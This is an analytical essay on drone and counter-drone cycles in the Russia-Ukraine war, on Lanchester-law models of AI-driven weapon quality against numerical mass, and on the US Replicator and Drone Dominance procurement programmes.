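Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the main new model, the Geran-4, uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors. Russia responded with it within a few months of Ukraine's success, but had been preparing for much longer. Russia used an Iranian-made jet version of the Shahed against Ukraine in January 2024 and put a Chinese jet engine on the old airframe in early 2025. That airframe couldn't withstand hard turns at high speed,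 so Russian engineers had to redesign it before they could mass-produce a good jet drone.

Ukraine had the same two and a half years of warning and used them poorly. Eight companies said last winter that their interceptors were ready for jet drones, but combat showed they were not (Mukhina, *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*, 2026). At the end of August 2026, Ukraine was still testing four candidate interceptors (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones*, 2026).

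The defence then improved quickly. Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of jet drones in September and nearly 60 percent in late October, according to *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026). On 6 December the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80 percent or more, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). Ukraine had already stopped 84 percent in one daytime raid on 30 September, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026).

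### Do cycles really last weeks?

The table gives the time since first use in brackets, except for jet drones, where it gives the time since mass use began in June 2026.

| Weapon | First use | First effective answer | Answer in wide use | Next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | 2022 | Jamming, March 2023 (several months) | During 2023 | None that worked; Ukraine stopped using it |
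| JDAM-ER bomb | February 2023 | Jamming, by April 2023 (weeks) | Summer 2023 (5 months) | New guidance, May 2023 (3 months); seekers ordered May 2024 (15 months) |
| Radio-controlled FPV drone | Early 2023 | Smaller jammers, during 2023 (under a year) | 2024 (1 to 2 years) | Fibre-optic drones, spring to August 2024 (12 to 19 months) |
| Fibre-optic drone | Spring to August 2024 | Road nets, partial, by August 2025 (12 to 17 months) | Still spreading in August 2025 | Longer cables |
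| AI terminal guidance | 2024 | No specific answer reported | – | – |
| Propeller Shahed, against interceptor drones | September 2022 | 2025 (about 3 years) | Spring 2026 (3.5 years) | Jet drones in quantity, June 2026 (3 years 9 months) |
| Jet Shahed | January 2024; in quantity June 2026 | 55% stopped, September 2026 (3 months) | 80% stopped, December 2026 (6 months) | Faster jets, in development by October 2026 |

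The fastest responses used equipment already at the front. Russia had deployed jammers before the first JDAM-ER arrived, so it mainly had to adjust how it used them. Software updates were similarly quick. New hardware usually took a few months to a year, and getting it to most units took longer still.

The most quoted figure comes from Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, who gave Congress a statement in March 2024. The blog Isegoria (2024) quotes him as saying that a new weapon's peak efficiency lasts "only about 2 weeks before countermeasures emerge", and that the Excalibur shell fell from 70 percent effectiveness to 6 percent after six weeks. In a news report copied into an aviation forum, *Ukraine War Thread Part 2*, Patt says the same fall took "a matter of a few months", citing the RUSI researcher Jack Watling. Ukraine had been using Excalibur since the previous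 year, and it had been useful for months, so six weeks could at most describe how fast it failed once the new jamming began.

Other estimates measure different delays. Lieutenant General Antonio Aguto, who led the American group coordinating allied military aid to Ukraine, said at a US Army event in late 2023 that opponents could disrupt or counter some new capabilities "within weeks or months" of their first use, according to Defense One. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* puts the delay between Ukrainian innovations and Russian changes at three to six months. That range fits the hardware changes with known dates better than the two-week estimate does, though the interceptors and the nets took longer.

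There is little sign that countermeasure cycles shortened overall through 2026. Ukraine responded to mass jet drone attacks much faster than it built interceptors for propeller drones, but it already had the radars, acoustic sensors, trained crews and factories from the earlier effort. Russia changed its antennas less often as 2025 went on. Russia is also building jet drones that fly at 800 kilometres an hour, and Ukraine says it is working on ways to stop them, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*.

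Fast responses on both sides make a decisive advantage less likely. *Evolution Not Revolution* (CNAS, 2024), which drew on field research, found that drones had given neither army a decisive edge, partly because each side kept responding to the other's innovations.

### More interceptions, almost as many drones getting through

Higher production can offset the benefit of a better countermeasure. Russia launched about 640 jet drones a week in September, and at a 55 percent interception rate roughly 290 got past the defences. In the week of 22–28 November it launched 1,126 and Ukraine shot down 871, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). The interception rate had risen to 77 percent, but 255 drones still got past because Russia's extra launches offset most of the improvement. At the September interception rate, about 510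 would have got past.

Ukraine's defence against jet drones is also hard to expand. F-16 fighters make 40 percent of its jet drone kills, and Drapatyi said their air-to-air missiles were in short supply. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that jet drones threaten the cheap layer of air defence rather than the missile layer, and that the cheap layer keeps the whole system affordable. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*, a Ukrainian military spokesperson said in September that new interceptors had tested well but that the army now needed them in quantity, and credited the Russians with knowing how to scale.

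Meduza cites estimates that a jet drone costs Russia several times as much as the old model. Russia still plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to Russian documents described by Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

Fibre-optic drones are the clearest case of one side inventing a weapon and the other deploying it first in large numbers. Kyiv underestimated the drones, so factory capacity alone doesn't explain that outcome. Money also matters. Kostiuk and colleagues found that the Ukrainian government could afford only about a third of what its arms industry could make. A larger industrial base helps the side that recognises an effective weapon or countermeasure early and funds its production.

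### Would other wars be similar?

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both buy Chinese chips, magnets, motors and batteries, and Russia also gets antennas and jet engines from China. So each army can redesign a drone around parts that suppliers already sell. A country that lost access to those parts in a war with China would probably respond more slowly than either army has, while China would keep its own suppliers.

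The weapons are also simple enough that workers can tape a modem to a Geran and learn from the next night's raid whether it helps. A navy can't test a new submarine design that way, or accept the loss of hundreds of prototypes. Engineers also learn faster from a thousand drones a week than from a missile that the enemy fires twice a year.

A fairly static front has made defence easier. RUSI found that Russian air defences became much more effective once crews had set them up around known, fairly fixed positions. Nets and rows of jammers would protect an advancing army or a fleet at sea much less well. The United States could also attack jammers from the air more effectively than Ukraine could in 2023, so its guided weapons might stay accurate for longer.

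Even in Ukraine, some weapons still lack an effective countermeasure. Ukraine intercepted only 8 percent of Russian ballistic missiles between September and November 2026, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). RUSI's *Iskander* finds that the interception rate for one type of ballistic missile has been declining since around 2024, when it was 15 percent for the year in areas defended by American Patriot batteries. Russia has used ballistic missiles since the first day of the war, and Ukraine has had Western help against them. Quiet submarines and stealth aircraft could be even harder to counter, because a defender first has to find them, and the sensors for that take years to develop and build.

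## When does better AI beat larger numbers?

The countermeasures that appeared in Ukraine often reduced a weapon's effect without eliminating it. The leader in AI could therefore have better individual weapons, and the rival would need more weapons to compensate. How many more depends on how the two forces find and shoot at each other.

### Lanchester's laws

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the standard equations for comparing quality with numbers in 1916. M. Osipov had published similar ones in a Russian military journal a year earlier. Suppose the leader has B weapons, each of which destroys b of the rival's weapons a month. The rival has R weapons, each of which destroys r of the leader's. If every weapon can aim at any enemy weapon, then:

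monthly change in B = −r × R

monthly change in R = −b × B

So b × B² and r × R² shrink at the same rate, 2 × b × r × B × R a month, and the difference between them stays constant. Whichever is larger at the start stays larger, and the other side runs out of weapons first. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls these two quantities the sides' fighting strengths. Under this "square law", strength is quality times the square of numbers. A leader with 100 weapons against 300 needs weapons nine times as effective to match its rival's strength.

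Numbers count twice because a force three times as large fires three times as many shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over three times as many targets. Quality also has two parts because it is the ratio of b to r. The leader reaches a ratio of nine if its weapons kill three times as fast and are three times as hard to destroy.

Under the square law, a weapon's effectiveness has to rise with the square of its price to justify the expense. If one aircraft costs five times as much as another, the same budget buys a fifth as many, so each has to be 25 times as effective.

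Numbers matter less when weapons can't aim at individual targets. If artillery fires blindly into a wood, its kills depend on the number of guns and on how densely the enemy is packed there. A larger force then offers more targets, which cancels one of its two advantages. Strength becomes quality times numbers (the "linear law"), so a leader outnumbered three to one needs only three times the quality to match its rival.

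MacKay shows that a small, superior force can win where the square law predicts it will lose, even when both sides aim. Take 100 excellent weapons against 1,000 ordinary ones, with a quality ratio of 50. Under the square law, the 1,000 win. But suppose the better weapons always have a target in reach, while most of the ordinary ones never get into position to fire. In MacKay's version of the equations, the larger force is down to about 80 by the time the smaller one has lost half its weapons, and the remaining 50 then win easily. Crowding can also limit the advantage of numbers. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, concentrating forces stops helping once extra units no longer have room to move and fire.

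### Adding production

Lanchester's equations describe a battle between forces that receive no replacements. In a long war, factories keep adding weapons. Let the leader build pB weapons a month and the rival pR:

monthly change in B = pB − r × R

monthly change in R = pR − b × B

One more quantity is useful here, a time τ equal to 1/√(br). *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that two evenly matched forces without replacements both shrink exponentially at the rate √(br), so τ is the time in which each falls to about 37 percent of its original size. It is short when weapons destroy each other quickly and long when they don't. Now define:

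S = √b × (B + τ × pB) − √r × (R + τ × pR)

Substituting the two production equations shows that S changes at the rate S/τ. If it starts above zero it keeps growing, and if it starts below zero it keeps falling, so its sign at the start decides the war. The leader wins if:

b × (pB + B/τ)² > r × (pR + R/τ)²

If neither side has stocks, this reduces to b × pB² > r × pR², which is the square law with monthly output in place of numbers. A rival that builds five times as many weapons therefore loses only if the leader's weapons are more than 25 times as effective.

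To offset a rival that builds five times as many weapons, the leader has to destroy five enemy weapons for each one it loses. At the balance point, it has only a fifth as many weapons in the field, so each one has to kill 25 times as fast as an enemy weapon to achieve that exchange ratio. Under the linear law, by contrast, five times the quality is enough to offset five times the output.

Weapons already in stock can reverse the result. Suppose the leader builds 100 weapons a month and the rival 500, but each of the leader's is 16 times as effective. Each side's score below is its stock plus τ months of output, with the leader's total multiplied by four, the square root of 16.

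| Case | τ in months | Leader's score | Rival's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stocks | 5 | 2,000 | 2,500 | Rival wins after 11 months |
| 500 weapons each at the start | 5 | 4,000 | 3,000 | Leader wins after 6 months |
| 500 each, all weapons kill a quarter as fast | 20 | 10,000 | 10,500 | Rival wins after 73 months |

In the last case the rival's factories win it the war, but only after six years, and few governments would fight that long for an island. The model also leaves out transport, training and attacks on the factories, and it assumes each side has a single type of weapon whose quality never changes.

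Under the square law, the quality advantage needed to offset larger numbers grows with the square of the output gap. Offsetting China's lead of 1.6 to 1 in manufacturing value added would take about 2.6 times the quality, while offsetting a gap of 20 to 1, which is plausible for small drones, would take 400 times.

### How well do the laws fit real battles?

Lanchester's equations fit data from real battles badly. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) used daily records of these two large Second World War battles. They found that none of three versions fitted well: the square law, the linear law, and the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejected the square and linear laws. For six battles of the 1982 Falklands War, Pincombe and Pincombe found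 that models of this family explained at most 10 percent of the variation.

Under the square law, the Soviet share of losses at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, should have fallen on days when the Soviet Union had relatively more soldiers in action. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, found that it rose. This may be partly because commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting, which makes it hard to separate the effect of numbers from the effect of heavier fighting.

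At Kursk, daily Soviet losses correlated closely (0.89) with the weight of small-arms ammunition German troops used that day multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers facing them. For most of the battle, however, the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers there. Counting soldiers or tanks may therefore overlook what causes losses, and a state that can supply more ammunition may gain more than its number of weapons would suggest.

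Air combat is closer to what Lanchester had in mind. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, found that British losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power of 1.2, and German losses with the same number to the power of 0.9. If Germany doubled its sorties, British losses rose about 2.3 times and German losses about 1.9 times. Under the square law, German losses would not have risen at all. Germany's numerical advantage therefore counted to the power of 1.3 instead of 2, so five times the numbers would offset about eight times the quality.

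The equations can't forecast a war between the United States and China. ASPI's *Geek of the week* adds that they work best when the two sides' weapons are about equally effective, which a large AI lead would change. They can still give a rough range. To offset a fivefold gap in output, the AI leader probably needs weapons five to 25 times as effective, and nearer five if its opponent's weapons rarely get a clear shot.

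### Biddle on the use of forces

The records from Kursk make much more sense when the battle is divided into phases. Pincombe and colleagues describe earlier work that separated German attacks on prepared defences, attacks on hasty ones, defence against counterattacks, and withdrawal. All three laws then explained about 80 percent of the variation in losses, but so did a model that used only the average losses in each phase and ignored the number of soldiers. The soldiers' task and the type of position they faced therefore mattered more than how many of them there were.

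The political scientist Stephen Biddle made a similar argument about whole wars in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that the armies that have survived modern firepower since about 1918 are those that disperse, use cover, move in small units while other weapons suppress the enemy's fire, and hold reserves behind a deep defence. He calls this the modern system of force employment. Better weapons do far more damage to an army that hasn't mastered this system than to one that has, so new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but doesn't decide wars between two skilled ones.

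Biddle's study of the battle of 73 Easting gives a different reading of the Gulf War, Leopold Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technical lead can do. In that battle, American cavalry destroyed much of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade in one afternoon with very few losses. The Iraqis had dug in so poorly that their positions were visible, and they had posted too few sentries. In computer simulations of the battle, American losses rose sharply when those mistakes were removed, even though the Americans kept their thermal sights and better tanks. The one-sided result therefore depended on Iraqi mistakes as well as American technology.

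In Lanchester's terms, dispersal and concealment force the enemy to fire without aiming. Cheap drones have succeeded in Ukraine partly because of how the armies fight. An article in Foreign Affairs notes that neither side has air superiority, and neither has managed large combined-arms manoeuvres since mid-2023. Instead, small groups of infantry probe fixed lines through minefields, within easy reach of short-range quadcopters. The same drones might matter much less in a war at sea or against an army that controls the air.

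AI could weaken Biddle's argument in two ways. Sensors and software good enough to find every dug-in tank would take away the protection of cover. An army could also use AI to plan the dispersal, timing and supporting fire that used to take years of training. If the rival's soldiers are the less experienced, its army would gain the most from this. Nobody has yet tested either possibility in a war between two strong states.

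### Where returns to AI quality level off

Better aim can help only so much, because a weapon can't hit more than 100 percent of the time. Raising a drone's hit rate from 10 to 90 percent makes it nine times as effective, which offsets a threefold disadvantage in numbers under the square law. Going from 90 to 100 percent makes it only 11 percent more effective. A one-way drone also ordinarily destroys at most one target, so a leader that relies on such drones needs at least one for every target, however good its software is.

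Physical limits remain even when the software is nearly perfect. A camera can't see through thick smoke, and a one-kilogram warhead won't sink a destroyer. Stealth also has diminishing returns. The range at which a radar detects an aircraft is proportional to the fourth root of its radar reflection, so designers have to shrink the reflection 16-fold to halve the range. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that further improvements in stealth are becoming less valuable because networks of radars, satellites and other sensors can detect an aircraft from several kinds of signal at once.

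Good guidance also spreads. *The LLM Mirage* reports that Ukraine is using models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. A Chinese-made dataset called *Zhousidun* is used to train software to recognise radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither task needs a frontier model. If the rival's guidance is a year behind but already hits most of the time, the remaining gap will matter less than the price of the drone. Ruzic (2026) goes further in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, arguing that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards choices that get more lethality out of AI than well-funded Western procurement does.

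### Where they may not

The limits on how much AI can improve a weapon's ability to hit the enemy don't apply to its ability to avoid being hit. If better AI cuts a weapon's risk of destruction from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, each step multiplies its quality by ten. This gain matters for aircraft, ships and launchers that fight repeatedly, but much less for a one-way drone, which only has to survive until it reaches its target.

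Command offers larger gains, because a good commander can change how the forces meet. MacKay shows that if the smaller side can split the larger one into equal groups and fight them one after another, the larger side's strength is divided by the number of groups. An AI leader outnumbered three to one would normally need weapons of nine times the quality to match its enemy. If it could catch the enemy in ten separate groups, it would win with weapons of only equal quality and have about 32 percent of its force left. Planning software that could reliably divide the enemy this way would be worth more than any likely improvement in a missile seeker.

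Targeting can change the contest in the same way. Suppose 1,000 enemy drones depend on ten control stations. Shooting down the drones takes at least 1,000 interceptors, but destroying the stations, once found, takes perhaps 20 missiles. A leader with better AI might find such weak points sooner, or design a weapon that makes the rival's large stock of equipment irrelevant. This is probably the best argument that better AI gives a large advantage. The effect is also the hardest to measure, because a quality ratio can't be assigned to a weapon that makes it pointless to compare the two sides' equipment.

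Several analysts rank information above numbers. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) describe a race for "analytic superiority" in which better data and models are critical. Kasapoglu, at the Hudson Institute, argues that Ukraine uses robots, AI and data to wear down a Russian army it can't match in size.

The evidence on AI as a commander is thinner. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine language models on military decisions and found that the large commercial ones scored above 0.65 for decision quality even in highly complex scenarios. Small models that could run on field equipment mostly scored below 0.25. So a model small enough to guide a drone would command poorly, and a lead in frontier AI could last in this role. But the models often failed to follow military doctrine when the enemy had overwhelming numbers or technology, which is when an outnumbered country with better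 AI would most need them. Those results date from March, and newer models may do better.

Weisiger doubts that even perfect intelligence would win consistently. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so no plan works against everything they might do. Germany's 1940 attack through the Ardennes succeeded because French and British commanders took too long to recognize it as the main attack. If they had reacted sooner, they could have cut off the German spearhead. An AI might have identified the best gamble available, but its success would still have depended on how the enemy responded.

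Deception helps the side that wants to stay hidden, and it needs both AI and factories. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception as well as for mass. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the report's idea of "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. The report points out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is a weak reason to expect deception to work, because an army can often manage with an approximate answer. The report's stronger point is that no AI can analyse information it doesn't have. A side that can build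 hundreds of thousands of decoys might therefore confuse a much better system, provided the decoys are realistic enough.

### Air combat and swarms

The RAND report applies the square law to a future air war. In ScienceBlog's account, one side has 300 autonomous jets and the other has 950 cheaper drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. The jets would win if each were slightly more than ten times as lethal as a drone.

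The factor of nine comes from the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. RAND's analysts suggest that this is about the best any side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. One pair of aircraft is a weak basis for such a ceiling, and some exchange ratios have been far more lopsided. In June 1982, Israeli pilots shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon and lost almost none in air combat. The Israelis used radar aircraft to watch the Syrians take off and jammed their radio links to ground controllers. Much of Israel's advantage came from information and command, where a lead in AI would also matter most. However, Syria wasn't Israel's peer in the air, and China would be a far more capable opponent.

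A leader can also turn better AI into larger numbers. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it like a missile instead of flying it constantly for training. ScienceBlog reports that China's crewed J-20 would cost about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie, so the United States could buy more aircraft for the same money. To make up for that, each J-20 would have to be 22 times as effective as a robotic fighter under the square law, or 4.7 times under the linear law.

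Live in the Future reports that on 17 June 2026 the US Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril for autonomous combat aircraft that cost under $25 million each and are cheap enough to lose. They will fly alongside crewed fighters. In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, Moscioni (2025) expects drones to keep that role. MacKay shows that, under Lanchester's equations, the strength of a mixed force is its average quality times the square of its total numbers. If 100 crewed jets have a quality of nine, adding 200 drones with a quality of one lowers the average to 3.7 but raises the force's strength from 90,000 to 330,000. The force gains this strength only if the enemy has to shoot at the drones as well as the jets.

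Most of the evidence about AI pilots comes from tests. In August 2020, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does. American researchers have since flown an AI-controlled F-16 against a crewed one, but no air force has fought a campaign with AI-controlled fighters.

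Large autonomous swarms have seen little combat either. CNAS (2024) found that both armies in Ukraine used drones in "stacks", in which different types work together under human control, rather than in swarms that coordinate themselves. Drones that can find and strike a target without continuous control still number in the thousands, compared with millions that people fly remotely. There is much better evidence that simply saturating defences works. Military Strategy Magazine cites the 2026 Iran war, in which missiles and drones got through even robust air defences because there were too many to stop.

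Saturating a defense is often cheap for the attacker. According to Foreign Policy, an American ally once fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 drone, and NATO fighters used missiles costing over $1 million each against Russian drones in Polish airspace. These prices exaggerate the problem, since a $2 million interceptor is worth its price if it saves a $2 billion destroyer. The defender's difficulty is running out of interceptors, because once a ship has fired its last one, the next drone gets through.

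### Does an army run by advanced AI still need constant resupply?

Weisiger expects it would, partly because modern armies have so much firepower. Another reason is that a weapon that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target, so the better it is, the more effort the enemy will put into destroying it.

Ukraine's consumption of drones fits this argument. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine made four million military drones in 2025 and plans to make seven million in 2026. Large numbers can also discourage the enemy from shooting. CNAS found that Ukrainian troops sometimes ignored Russian surveillance drones because they knew Russia would replace them. AEI's *The Future of War* predicts that in a war between the United States and China, both sides would fairly soon exhaust much of their stock of stealth aircraft, hypersonic missiles and advanced air defences,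 which are hard to replace.

But most of Ukraine's drones are ammunition, which an army uses up whether or not the enemy shoots them down. Weisiger's claim about aircraft, launchers and other reusable equipment is less certain, because it depends on how well AI protects them. Suppose an air force has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 30 times a month. If each flight carries a 1 percent risk of loss, the force loses about 260 in a month, more than any country could replace. At 0.1 percent it loses about 30, which a large industry might be able to replace. The Gulf War coalition needed almost no replacements, because the war ended before its losses mattered.

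Weisiger accepts that a strong AI-equipped military would crush an unprepared one, and limits the argument to wars between peers. If the AI lead is large enough, the side that is behind might no longer be a peer, however many factories it has. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* takes nearly the opposite view, that whoever innovates, buys and adapts first often gains an edge the other side can't overcome. Its example, the British tank of the First World War, is weak, because the war lasted another two years after tanks first fought. The war in Ukraine fits Weisiger's account better for leads of a few months or a year, but it doesn't show what would happen if one side's AI were decades ahead in weapons research.

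The need for ammunition is harder to avoid, even for a leader that loses no aircraft or launchers. If the rival sends 500,000 drones a month, the leader needs at least that many interceptors, or guns, lasers and microwave weapons that can each stop many drones. Otherwise it has to find and hit the factories, depots and launch crews before the drones can be used, and do so faster than the rival can replace what it loses.

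## Can the United States build cheap autonomous weapons in quantity?

Since 2023, the Pentagon has run two programmes to buy enough cheap drones for a long war. The first, Replicator, missed its target, and most of the companies in the second, Drone Dominance, delivered their first orders late. The United States had the world's best AI throughout, so both programmes show how much a lead in AI helps a country that has too few factories for a particular weapon.

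### Precise mass

For decades, armies had to choose between accuracy and numbers. Guided missiles usually hit their targets but cost so much that even rich countries bought only a few thousand. Unguided shells and rockets were cheap but mostly missed. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that armies no longer have to choose. Commercial cameras, satellite navigation and small computers are now cheap enough to put accurate guidance into weapons that an army can afford to lose. Horowitz called the result "precise mass" in a 2024 article for Foreign Affairs.

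A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, while LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed drone, costs about $35,000. The drones are appealing because the United States can buy about 57 of them for the price of one Tomahawk. Each drone is slower and carries a much smaller warhead, but the defender has to stop all 57.

The Pentagon turned to cheap autonomous weapons because of China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, which was meant to field "multiple thousands" of them within 18 to 24 months. She said China's biggest advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. The United States couldn't match China's shipbuilding in a few years, but it might build thousands of small autonomous weapons, which cost less, put fewer people at risk and are quicker to update.

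### What happened to Replicator

Hicks used Replicator to buy weapons that the armed forces were already developing, sooner and in larger numbers, rather than set up a new weapons programme with its own large budget. The Pentagon found about $500 million for it in 2024 and asked for a similar sum for 2025. If the average system cost $100,000, $1 billion would buy 10,000, so the budget was large enough for the goal as long as the weapons were cheap.

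The Pentagon first chose the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that a soldier launches from a tube. Its later choices included the Altius-600M attack drone, two reconnaissance drones and several uncrewed boats. It also hired companies to write software that would let drones from different makers work together. Deliveries began in May 2024, nine months after the announcement.

Press reports put the number delivered by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds. The Pentagon kept most of the quantities secret, so outsiders can't check that figure or break it down by type. According to the same reports, deliveries fell short because some systems were unreliable, others were too expensive or too slow to make, and the Pentagon had trouble finding software that could control large numbers of different drones at once.

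In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), the transcript of a March hearing, describes DAWG as working on larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, testified, but nobody at the hearing gave a total for Replicator. The committee's chairman said that American forces had fired LUCAS drones at Iran a few days earlier, their first use of one-way attack drones in combat.

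### 30,000 drones in five months

The Drone Dominance Program began in July 2025 and buys smaller weapons, mainly FPV drones. It has $1.1 billion for four rounds of competition, about six months apart. Travis Metz, who runs it, told the senators that the Pentagon used to buy from written requirements and now buys what performs well in front of soldiers. For the first round, the Pentagon invited 25 companies to Fort Benning, Georgia, where about 100 service members flew the drones for two weeks after two hours of training on each type. The Pentagon published its quantities and prices in advance, so companies knew what they would earn if they won.

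The contest ended on 1 March 2026, and the Pentagon promised the winners orders for 30,000 drones within days. At $5,000 each, that came to $150 million. The 11 winning companies had to deliver half in two and a half months and the rest within four and a half, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. The programme's public order tracker allows a comparison with that schedule:

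| Date in 2026 | Ordered | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 30,000 announced | 0 |
| June | 20,000 | 2,960, of which the Pentagon had accepted 1,040 |
| 25 August | 22,320 | 13,440, some still awaiting inspection |

The June figures come from Breaking Defense (2026) and the August ones from Roblin. By late August, when the whole order was due, the companies had delivered 60 percent of the drones on the tracker, or 45 percent of the 30,000 first announced. Only three companies had finished: Neros, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones, the American arm of a Ukrainian manufacturer. In mid-September the number was still three, according to Kommersant's summary of a Bloomberg report.

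Official figures for the size of the order differ. *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), published in June by the War Department (the Pentagon's new name), quotes Metz as saying that the department had ordered 30,000 drones. The tracker listed 20,000 that month, partly because the company in third place had no contract yet.

The drones improved quickly. In the first round, only 24 percent of them managed to fly 10 kilometres. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in the second round, held in Colorado in late summer, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second-round winners.

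Reuters reported in July that total American orders would be just under 200,000 by February 2027. Metz expects Ukraine to make between six and seven million FPV drones in 2026, or roughly 500,000 a month. At that rate, Ukraine would make 200,000 in 12 days, and it would take about 19 hours to make the 13,440 that American companies delivered in more than five months. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that China could quickly reach a similar monthly rate. The American total counts orders, and deliveries fell far behind orders in the first round.

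### Money, rules, software or factories?

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a research scholar and former Army aviation officer, identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American military's use of AI, with autonomous drones as the main example. Steckler finds that institutions, technology and industry all contribute. Decades of military superiority have left the armed forces with set habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base. A total war against an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers, because leaders would approve spending and commanders would accept new tools, but it wouldn't immediately supply missing parts, build factories or finish difficult software.

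The two drone programmes mostly fit that account. Procurement was the easiest problem to fix. Before Drone Dominance, the Pentagon paid $30,000 to $40,000 for a type of small drone that its adversaries bought for about $500, according to Owen West, a senior adviser to the programme. The programme's first round cut the price to $5,000, and the Pentagon placed orders within days of getting test results.

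Senator Jeanne Shaheen objected that a competition every six months is still too slow, because Ukrainians had told her they changed their drones every two weeks. Metz answered that companies can update the software much faster than the airframe, in some cases nightly. That is a fair reply, because most hardware changes in Ukraine whose dates are known also took months.

The orders are so small because the programme is short of money. Six million drones at $5,000 each would cost $30 billion a year, 27 times the programme's whole budget. Senator Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that even $2 billion seemed "totally inadequate". Roblin explicitly rules out a shortage of money as the reason for the late deliveries.

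The Trump administration has asked for far more. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the defence budget for the next fiscal year includes about $55 billion for autonomous weapons, of which around $17 billion would buy uncrewed systems. Congress had not approved the budget by the end of October, and Kommersant notes that the money could be at risk if Democrats won either chamber in the midterm elections.

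Testing is harder to judge. As of the August tracker, three companies had delivered drones that the Pentagon had not yet accepted. Roblin suggests that inspectors may have found problems with the parts, or that the paperwork was slow. If a supplier used a forbidden or faulty component, the inspection worked as intended. Steckler recommends modernising tests but keeping them, because soldiers won't use a weapon they don't trust and a bad one can get them killed.

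Software held up Replicator more than it has held up Drone Dominance, because controlling a mixed swarm is much harder than guiding one drone. Steckler finds that American drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. Some of the drones at Fort Benning could recognise a target and steer themselves over the last 100 metres, which Ukrainian drones were already doing. West hopes to add much more autonomy by the second or third round and, by 2027, to have drones that can dominate any battlefield.

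Even excellent software would offset only part of the gap in numbers. If an American drone hit its target 80 percent of the time and a cheaper foreign one 20 percent of the time, 200,000 American drones would score 160,000 hits, while six million foreign drones would score 1.2 million.

The remaining constraint is factories, especially those that make parts. Roblin attributes the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors and speed controllers that the American military can legally buy, since the rules exclude many of the Chinese parts that Ukraine and Russia use. Assembly seems to be a smaller problem. Neros, which specialised early in mass production, had shipped all 2,400 of its drones by June and won an order for 2,000 more. The other companies needed many of the same scarce parts, so when one company fills an order quickly, there may be fewer parts left for the rest.

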